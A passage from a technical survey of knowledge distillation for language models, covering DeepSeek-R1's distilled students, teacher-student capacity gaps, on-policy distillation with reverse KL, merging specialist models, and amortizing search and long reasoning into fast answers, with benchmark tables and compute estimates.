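The next model, phi-1.5, extended the approach to common sense and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic text, which the researchers generated from 20,000 carefully selected topics to keep the teacher from repeating similar lessons. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used keywords drawn at random from web pages for the same purpose. In *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Abdin, Eldan and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier Phi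 models had largely distilled GPT-4. They reported that the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, which they took as evidence that their methods went beyond distillation.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces, along with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

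*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek made the training data. An intermediate version of R1 answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers and removed those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. The full set came to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on it for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student this way takes about a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain a model of the same size on 10 trillion tokens.

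The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
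| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then a leading general model, at competition mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o on science and programming. The base model mattered as well as size, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better on AIME than the Qwen student half its size.

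Distilling R1 into a smaller model reduces computation by less than it reduces the parameter count. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. By the 2N rule, the 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but almost as much computation per token. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's computation per token and scores 24 points lower on AIME.

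### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on math, code and science problems, then compared the result with the distilled model of the same size.

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
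|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Part of the reason may lie in how this kind of reinforcement learning gets its signal. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and the software gives each attempt a value:

value = (its score − the average score of the 16) / the standard deviation of the 16 scores

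If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average, so the attempts provide no information about how to solve it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one success in only 15% of groups of 16. A teacher that can already solve the problem provides a worked solution straight away. At 512 attempts per step, the reinforcement learning run used over 5 million attempts, while distillation used 800,000 examples.

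The comparison leaves out the compute used to develop the teacher. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for the reinforcement learning behind R1 and its predecessor, and 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also notes that reinforcement learning after distillation could improve the students substantially.

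### Why imitation worked better in 2025

Several things had changed since Gudibande and colleagues' experiments.

| | Gudibande and colleagues, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | GPT-2 and the first LLaMA, up to 13 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion |
| Teacher's text | Mostly conversational answers | Mostly reasoning traces, averaging 6,000 to 7,000 tokens for mathematics and code |
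| Amount | Up to 150 million tokens | 4.3 billion tokens |
| Check for correctness | None | Kept only correct answers to reasoning problems |
| Main tests | Facts, general knowledge, coding | Mathematics, coding, science |

Neither study separated these factors. But in *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large improvement in mathematics from very little data, much of it wrong. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then sampled from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces, to reach 1,000 examples. They did not remove wrong answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the final set correct.

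Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME, from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. A large gain therefore requires neither billions of tokens nor a strict verifier. The selection of examples did matter, since a thousand chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more of AIME's 30 problems solved, and took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

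Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model's trillions of tokens of pretraining text contained large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning activated an ability the model already had. The base model's score of 84% on MATH500 fits this explanation, since it shows the model was already good at mathematics before it was trained on any traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) is also consistent with it. The paper found that when students were trained on traces, the tokens whose ranking shifted most were expressions such as "wait" and "but". In a sense these students also learned a style, but this style includes checking and revising their work. That helps a model solve a mathematics problem if it has already learned the mathematics, but does little when it lacks a fact.

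The model trained on a thousand examples scored lower on AIME than two models trained on more. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%, and Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 examples from R1, scored 63.3%. The teachers also differed, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap.

Muennighoff and colleagues also raised their model's AIME score to 56.7% by preventing it from stopping and adding "Wait" to its trace. They presented the rise in scores with longer traces as another result of their method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most of this pattern comes from cutting traces short, which lowers scores, and that the pattern appears in models with or without distillation.

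### Whether small models need weaker teachers

If the student's existing knowledge matters, the strongest teacher may not suit a small student. Li and colleagues tested this using ten student models and 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and separately compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

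| Student's parameters | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and larger ones with long traces. Teacher size had a weaker effect, and only the smallest students did clearly worse with the large teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter student specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general one of the same size, so the problem seems to be partly a lack of knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, higher than with either kind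 alone.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap* repeated these experiments with the same data and also reported the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases, distillation made the student worse, so the original comparison mostly measured which traces harmed the students less. The original comparison also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the strong teacher's main advantages.

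The researchers then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average. Each teacher could contribute every example it solved. Among the tasks where distillation helped, signs of a capacity gap appeared on 8 of 11 when the teachers differed in size, but on only 2 of 10 when they differed in trace length. The harm from long traces thus mostly disappeared, although it had been the clearer effect in Li and colleagues' results. On the two tasks where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples, its students did as well as the weaker teacher's students or better. That advantage largely vanished when both groups of students got the same amount of data. Most results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the counts are rough.

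### Many cheap attempts or a few expensive ones

If a strong teacher helps mainly by supplying more correct examples, a cheaper teacher might supply them by trying more often. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this before long reasoning traces were common. By the 2N rule, and assuming that both teachers write answers of the same length, a fixed compute budget allows

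attempts by the small teacher = attempts by the large teacher × (large teacher's size / small teacher's size)

With the same compute, a 9-billion-parameter teacher can make three attempts at a problem while a 27-billion-parameter teacher makes one. Suppose the small teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and the large one 50%. The small teacher then has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts, so it is the better choice. On a harder problem, where the rates are 2% and 20%, its chance in three attempts is only 6%, so the large teacher is better.

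On the MATH problems, the 9-billion-parameter teacher's attempts covered 11% more problems than the 27-billion-parameter teacher's and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. They also reached the right answer by wrong reasoning more often, by 7% in a human check of 50 solutions from each teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student still scored about 6% higher (relative) when trained on the smaller teacher's data than on the larger teacher's. Even the 27-billion-parameter model improved more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. The approach needs both a verifier to discard failed attempts and problems that the smaller teacher can sometimes solve.

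### Matching the text to the student

In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied how the difference between a teacher's answers and what the student would write affects training. Two teachers answered each of about 12,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each student on the answers to which it initially assigned the highest probability, and another copy on those to which it assigned the lowest. The table shows how many of ten tests each copy did better on.

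| Student's parameters | After one pass through the data | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Probable answers 10, improbable 0 | Probable 9, improbable 0, one tie |
| 3 billion | Probable 10, improbable 0 | Probable 10, improbable 0 |
| 4 billion | Probable 10, improbable 0 | Probable 6, improbable 3, one tie |
| 7 billion | Probable 8, improbable 0, two ties | Probable 3, improbable 6, one tie |
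| 8 billion | Probable 9, improbable 1 | Probable 1, improbable 9 |

Familiar answers gave faster gains at every size. With longer training, the two largest students gained more from unfamiliar answers, while the smallest often got stuck repeating the question or an intermediate step. The better data therefore depends on both the student and the length of training, which could help explain why the studies of teacher strength disagree. Size may not be the only cause, because the 7-billion-parameter student was a mathematics specialist and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students came from a newer model family. Dang and colleagues also reported each student's best score on each test from up to 20 saved versions, which makes small differences less reliable.

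A developer who controls the teacher can adapt it to the student. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher to match the probabilities of its 0.5-billion-parameter student. The student improved at first, but the teacher picked up the student's errors, and the teacher's accuracy on a test about dates fell from 59.2% to 43.8%. Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded the teacher for correct answers, for staying close to the student's probabilities at the tokens where the two differed most, and for keeping routine steps short. Students trained on the adapted teacher's text averaged 41.1% on four reasoning tests, compared with 37.4% for students of the original teacher. When students also trained on the teacher's probabilities, they averaged 45.5% with the adapted teacher and 39.2% with the original. The largest teacher in these main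 experiments had only 3 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the teacher's weights, so it can't be used with models available only as an online service.

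## Letting the student write and the teacher grade each token

A student trained only on a teacher's text learns to continue passages that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to pick the next token after a passage unlike its training examples, so another mistake becomes more likely. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance at each token of straying from the kind of text it was trained on, and never returns once it strays. The chance that it hasn't strayed is 37% after 1,000 tokens and almost zero after 10,000. The problem therefore matters most for long reasoning traces.

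In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for how a model chooses its outputs, and "on-policy" means the training text comes from the student.

### From the student's answer to a training signal

The method repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and answer in a single forward pass, which gives its probability for every token the student wrote. The teacher writes nothing.
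3. Software scores each token as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The updated student then answers new prompts.

Write s(v) for the student's probability of token v after some passage, and t(v) for the teacher's. On average, these scores push the student to reduce the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly:

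reverse KL = sum over all tokens v of s(v) × ln( s(v) / t(v) )

Training on the teacher's text or soft targets reduces the forward KL divergence instead, which swaps the two models:

forward KL = sum over all tokens v of t(v) × ln( t(v) / s(v) )

Suppose a student is partway through an algebra problem and the next word must be "factor", "expand" or "guess". Only the first two lead to the answer.

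| | Teacher | Student C | Student D | Score if C writes it | Score if D writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.34 | −0.67 | +0.39 |
| expand | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.33 | +3.89 | +0.40 |
| guess | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −3.50 |
| Reverse KL | | 0.62 | 0.89 | | |
| Forward KL | | 1.57 | 0.35 | | |

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it penalises student C heavily for almost ruling out "expand". Student D does well, although it writes "guess" a third of the time. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's own probability and favours student C, which has learned one sound method. Reverse KL suits a small student that can't copy everything the teacher does. The drawback is that the student's answers vary less, and Goyal and colleagues found variety useful when a model gets many attempts at a problem.

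The software can use the probability of the one token the student wrote instead of the full sum, because student D's scores at this point average −0.89 over many answers, which is the negative of the reverse KL. The developer still needs access to the teacher's probabilities, not just its text.

*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, shows how a 235-billion-parameter teacher graded a real mistake by a 4-billion-parameter student. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the reasoning before it.

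The method comes mainly from two 2023 papers. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* introduced GKD, a framework that can mix the student's text with fixed text and use different measures of divergence. In a test on school mathematics with a teacher and student of equal size, training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed text. MiniLLM used reverse KL and trained the student with reinforcement learning methods.

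### One score per token or one per answer

Reinforcement learning often gives a whole answer one score. If a 6,000-token solution ends in the wrong number, the score shows that the attempt failed but not where. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each of the 6,000 tokens.

Thinking Machines measured the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then distilling the trained model back into the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 training steps to reach its final performance, and distillation matched that performance in fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

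That saving applies only to copying a skill that reinforcement learning has already found. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, a search that distillation skips. The teacher's score measures only how likely the teacher is to write the same token, not whether the answer is right.

### Cost and accuracy

"Qwen3 Technical Report" (Alibaba, 2025) compared the two methods on a student already trained on a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures.

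| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results for a tenth of the GPU-hours, given a teacher that already existed.

Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning traces from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised that to 70%. The company estimated by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need about 2 million traces to reach 70%. On-policy distillation used 9 times less compute than training on the extra traces would if they already existed, and 30 times less if a teacher had to write them.

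These ratios cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. Including the first 400,000 traces, which both routes need, reduces the saving to a factor of three to five. The comparison also depends on a fine-tuning run that nobody carried out. However, the company counted compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher although it used one with 8 billion, so its figures overstate the compute that on-policy distillation needed.

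On-policy distillation saves compute mainly because it needs fewer tokens. With the earlier trillion-parameter teacher and 100-billion-parameter student, it takes about 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per token to generate the student's text, score it with the teacher and train the student, compared with about 2.6 × 10¹² when the teacher writes the text and the student is trained on it. Scoring can run faster than writing, though, because the teacher can process all the tokens of an answer in parallel.

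The initial fine-tuning matters because on-policy distillation scores only what the student writes, so the teacher can rarely reward a needed fact or technique that the student almost never produces. Thinking Machines therefore used ordinary training to teach a model about the company's internal documents, then used on-policy distillation to restore the instruction-following ability that this training had damaged.

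### Merging specialists into one model

By 2026, several developers were using on-policy distillation to combine models. They train several copies of one general model with reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of task, such as mathematics or software engineering. Another copy, the student, then answers prompts from every field, and the copy trained in that field scores each answer.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this method the primary technique for merging the abilities of its specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, while *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven and *Micius-Flash* (2026) four. DeepSeek and Solar compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while Motif uses only the token the student wrote. Micius-Flash uses forward KL on the student's text, so "on-policy" does not always imply reverse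 KL.

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with the alternatives on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column averages results across mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and includes two tests not shown.

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
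| Starting model | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on everything at once | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 48.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 47.8 | 53.7 | 39.6 | 33% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

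Fine-tuning on the specialists' text worked best for following instructions and much less well for software engineering. An agent repairing software works through many steps, so exposure bias may explain the difference.

Xiaomi used the same method on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. According to *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the merged model scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 67.8% and close to the specialist teacher's 74.2%. But on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, it rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while its teacher scored 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

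Merging specialists is not compression, because the specialists are usually the same size as the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) acknowledges this about its own experiments, in which a student recovered 97% of the average gain of six specialists. Such results show that a model can absorb skills from retrained copies of itself, but not that a much smaller model could absorb them.

### Teachers that reason differently

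Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a stronger teacher sometimes gave no benefit. Their students included the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. One teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher on competition mathematics.

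| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, original | 1.5 billion, retrained | Closed more than 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| 1.5 billion, original | 7 billion | No improvement |
| 1.5 billion, retrained | 1.5 billion, original | Lost the gains from reinforcement learning |
| 1.5 billion, retrained | 7 billion | Fell to about the same level |

In the last row, a teacher that scored higher than its student made the student worse. Li and colleagues explain that DeepSeek trained both models in the same way, so they make nearly the same predictions about text the smaller one writes. The larger model gets more answers right, but its predictions give the smaller one little new to learn. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model with further reinforcement learning was a much better teacher, so the difference in size was not the main obstacle.

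The teacher's reasoning also needs to be compatible with the student's. Li and colleagues measured compatibility by comparing the 16 tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability at each point. In a successful run, the share of tokens on both lists rose from 72% to 91%, but in failed runs it barely changed. When the teacher was a poor match, first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers improved the results.

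Researchers don't yet agree on how to recognise a good teacher in advance. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found that the strongest of four teachers worked worst, and proposed that a teacher's scores need to separate the student's right answers from its wrong ones. But Li and colleagues found that their failed 7-billion-parameter teacher separated them about as well as the successful one, at least when they averaged the scores over each answer.

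### Feedback late in an answer

The teacher's scores also become less useful as an answer gets longer. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over from a student partway through long mathematics solutions. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. Some decline is inevitable, since a later takeover leaves less of the solution to change. But long answers also hurt training. Limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per answer produced the best students, while limits of 10,000 or 15,000 made training unstable, and the instability started at the ends of answers.

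Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, studied this with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and three smaller students. Late in an answer, the teacher still disagreed with the student, but its scores varied less from token to token and so gave less indication of which choices mattered. The researchers took the student's four likeliest next tokens and measured the gap between the teacher's two highest scores among them. When that gap shrank sharply, they ignored the rest of the answer. The typical cut-off came 13% of the way through.

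The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, on which the teacher scored 62.2%.

| Student's parameters | Before distillation | Scoring the whole answer | Best fixed cut-off tried | Cut-off chosen for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.9 | 36.8 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| 4 billion | 32.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 8 billion | 33.8 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Ignoring the later text helped every student, but the evidence for choosing a separate cut-off for each answer is weaker. With 2, 16 or 32 candidate tokens instead of 4, the smallest student scored 38.7% to 39.3%, no better than with the best fixed cut-off.

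Student size mattered more than either refinement. Even with the best method, the smallest student closed only 41% of its gap to the teacher, while the largest closed 75%. The larger students may not be cheaper to run than the teacher. The teacher is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule the 4- and 8-billion-parameter students need more computation per token, although they use less memory.

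Li and colleagues doubt that on-policy distillation will extend easily to longer reasoning or to agents that work through many steps. MiMo-V2-Flash's result on software engineering is evidence that the method can work for agents when the teacher is a retrained copy of the student. The mathematics experiments do not show whether a much smaller student could learn such work this way.

### Which tokens the teacher helps with

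A teacher may give a token a low score because it leads to a mistake, or merely because the teacher would have written "4" instead of "four". To tell these cases apart, *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, an Apple study by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), estimated how often the student eventually reached the right answer after each possible next token, using tens of thousands of sampled continuations per question. The study then compared the change that would most increase the student's chance of success with the change that distillation would make, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to +1 (the same direction).

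They tested students of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and on MMLU. The teachers were three larger models and five versions of the student that could see worked solutions. On BoolQ, the average agreement was only about 0.03, with large differences between tokens. Across both tests, distillation pushed the student in a helpful direction at about 52% of the points they measured. This slight tendency can still add up over many tokens, but much of the signal is noise.

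The teachers were more useful on answers that the student ended up getting wrong. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, average agreement was 0.058 on those answers and 0.001 on the ones it got right. The best teacher also depended on the student. On BoolQ, the smaller student got a better signal from a copy of itself that was given a correct solution (0.047) than from any larger model (0.018 or less). For the larger student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 0.053 and the best copy of itself scored 0.050, a difference too small to show which was better.

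Armandpour and colleagues calculated that keeping only the helpful tokens would make the average signal 10 to 15 times stronger. They did not train any students this way, and a developer would not normally know which tokens to keep. The size of the disagreement between teacher and student is easy to measure, but it barely predicted whether the teacher's feedback would help.

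## Turning slow search and long reasoning into fast answers

In the methods described so far, the teacher is a separate model or a retrained copy of the student. It can also be the student itself, given more computation for each question. A model might search through possible moves in a game, write a long reasoning trace, or attempt a problem many times and take a majority vote. Training then teaches it to produce the resulting answer directly. This is called amortization because the model does the extra work once, in training, instead of repeating it at every use.

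### The loop and its break-even point

Amortization often runs as a loop:

1. Run a slow process, such as search, on many problems with the current network.
2. Keep the good results, such as the moves that the search favoured or the answers that passed a verifier.
3. Train the network to produce those results directly.
4. Run the slow process again with the improved network, which now starts from better guesses.

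*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this loop expert iteration and applies it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The slow process was tree search, which plays out many sequences of moves. A neural network learned to imitate the search, and its quick estimates guided the next round of searching. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why the loop needs both parts. Search finds a strong move for one position, but only the network can generalise to other positions.

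The loop saves compute only if the model answers enough questions afterwards:

break-even number of uses = (cost of slow answers for training + cost of training) / (cost of one slow answer − cost of one fast answer)

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports how many tokens Llama-2-70B used to judge which of two answers to a question was better. The slow method listed criteria, scored the answers on each one and averaged the scores, which took about 2,118 tokens per judgement. After training, the model wrote only 4. To make the training data, Yu and colleagues ran the slow method twice on each of 19,672 pairs of answers, which took about 83 million tokens.

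Suppose training made one pass over 1,000 tokens per pair. By the 2N and 6ND rules, training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so this adds the equivalent of 59 million generated tokens and brings the total to 142 million. Each later judgement saves 2,114 tokens, so distillation breaks even after about 67,000 judgements. A service that makes 10,000 judgements a day would reach that number in a week. Someone with only 5,000 pairs to judge would use 13 times as much compute on distillation as on running the slow method.

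### What search still adds in games

Games provide the clearest measurements, because researchers can turn off a program's search and see how much weaker it gets. DeepMind used the loop to build the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself and surpassed all its predecessors within 40 days. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess, and the open-source program Leela Chess Zero is based on the same design.

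*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between versions of these chess programs. The table gives their Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search in the last column ran 400 simulations per move.

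| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Networks with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's value network without search was almost as strong as AlphaZero with search, so better training had replaced nearly all of what search did for the older program. But search still added 440 points to Leela's own rating. Comparing the two programs gives only a rough guide to what the loop contributed, because they differ in size, design and training data.

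Ruoss and colleagues also tried to distil a conventional chess engine, Stockfish 16, into a network that does no search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, so the 15.3 billion estimates would take a single processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, and it played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

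The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. But it remained well short of its teacher, Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated 2,711 in the tournament, compared with 2,299 for the network. That gap implies that the network would score about 9% in games against Stockfish.

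Some of the network's weaknesses arise because it judges each position on its own. In a winning position it often gives several moves the same top score, and it can switch from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all five of its top moves above 99%, so the network's results include a little help from search. A chess master who looked at its games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

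The network doesn't save compute either. It has to evaluate about 30 legal moves per position and reads 79 tokens for each, so the 2N rule gives about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per move. Ruoss and colleagues call it impractically slow and expect it to do badly in computer tournaments that limit compute. If the fast answer takes more compute than the slow one, training the network won't save compute overall, however often it is used.

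Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search compute can be replaced by additional training compute. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells, then varied how many positions the search examined for each move. On the largest board, using ten times as much training compute cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. Search compute can't be reduced further once the search examines only one position per move.

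That rate gives another break-even point. Suppose a Hex program takes T FLOP to train and will use S FLOP on search over its lifetime. Training it ten times as much takes an extra 9T FLOP and saves fourteen fifteenths of S, so the extra training reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute were so easy to exchange, since he had expected search to need much less compute. He suggests that the two differ because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

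### From many attempts to one answer

*STaR* (2022) applied a similar loop to language models. A model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers keep the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails a problem, they give it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on both sets of reasoning and repeat the process.

The loop can't start unless the model sometimes succeeds. It failed to start with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, the model often guesses the right answer, so its bad reasoning enters the training data.

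This kind of training reduces the number of attempts a model needs, but each attempt still includes a full reasoning trace. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time and a verifier can recognise a correct answer. The model then needs five attempts on average. If training raises its success rate to 80%, the average falls to 1.25.

Yu and colleagues tried to remove the intermediate text as well. They had Llama-2-70B answer questions by several slow methods, generally kept the answers on which repeated runs agreed, and discarded everything the model had written before each answer. Then they fine-tuned the same model on the questions and final answers. The table shows its scores in percent.

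| Task | Slow method | Answering directly | Slow method's score | After distillation | Tokens, slow method and after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42 and 26 |
| Following a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112 and 50 |
| Trivia questions that include a biased opinion | Rewrite the question without the opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147 and 56 |
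| Choosing the better answer, as people judged it | Score each criterion separately | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118 and 4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Write out the steps | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270 and 18 |

On the first four tasks, the distilled model matched or beat the slow method. Checking for agreement raised the score on the last-letters task from 87.5% to 98.0%. Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the task. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the same task, filtered the same way, it scored 69.5%.

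Distillation did not help on the math benchmark GSM8K. Yu and colleagues trained a model on 7,461 questions, with answers chosen by majority vote over ten attempts. Although 57% of those answers were right, the model solved only 7% of the test problems. They concluded that mathematics requires a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks. In those tasks, the slow method mostly clarified the question or made a judgement more consistent, whereas in GSM8K the model has to calculate intermediate results and then use them.

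### Removing the steps gradually

Training on final answers alone gives a model no information about how to reach them. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used the written steps in training and then took them away a few at a time. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.)

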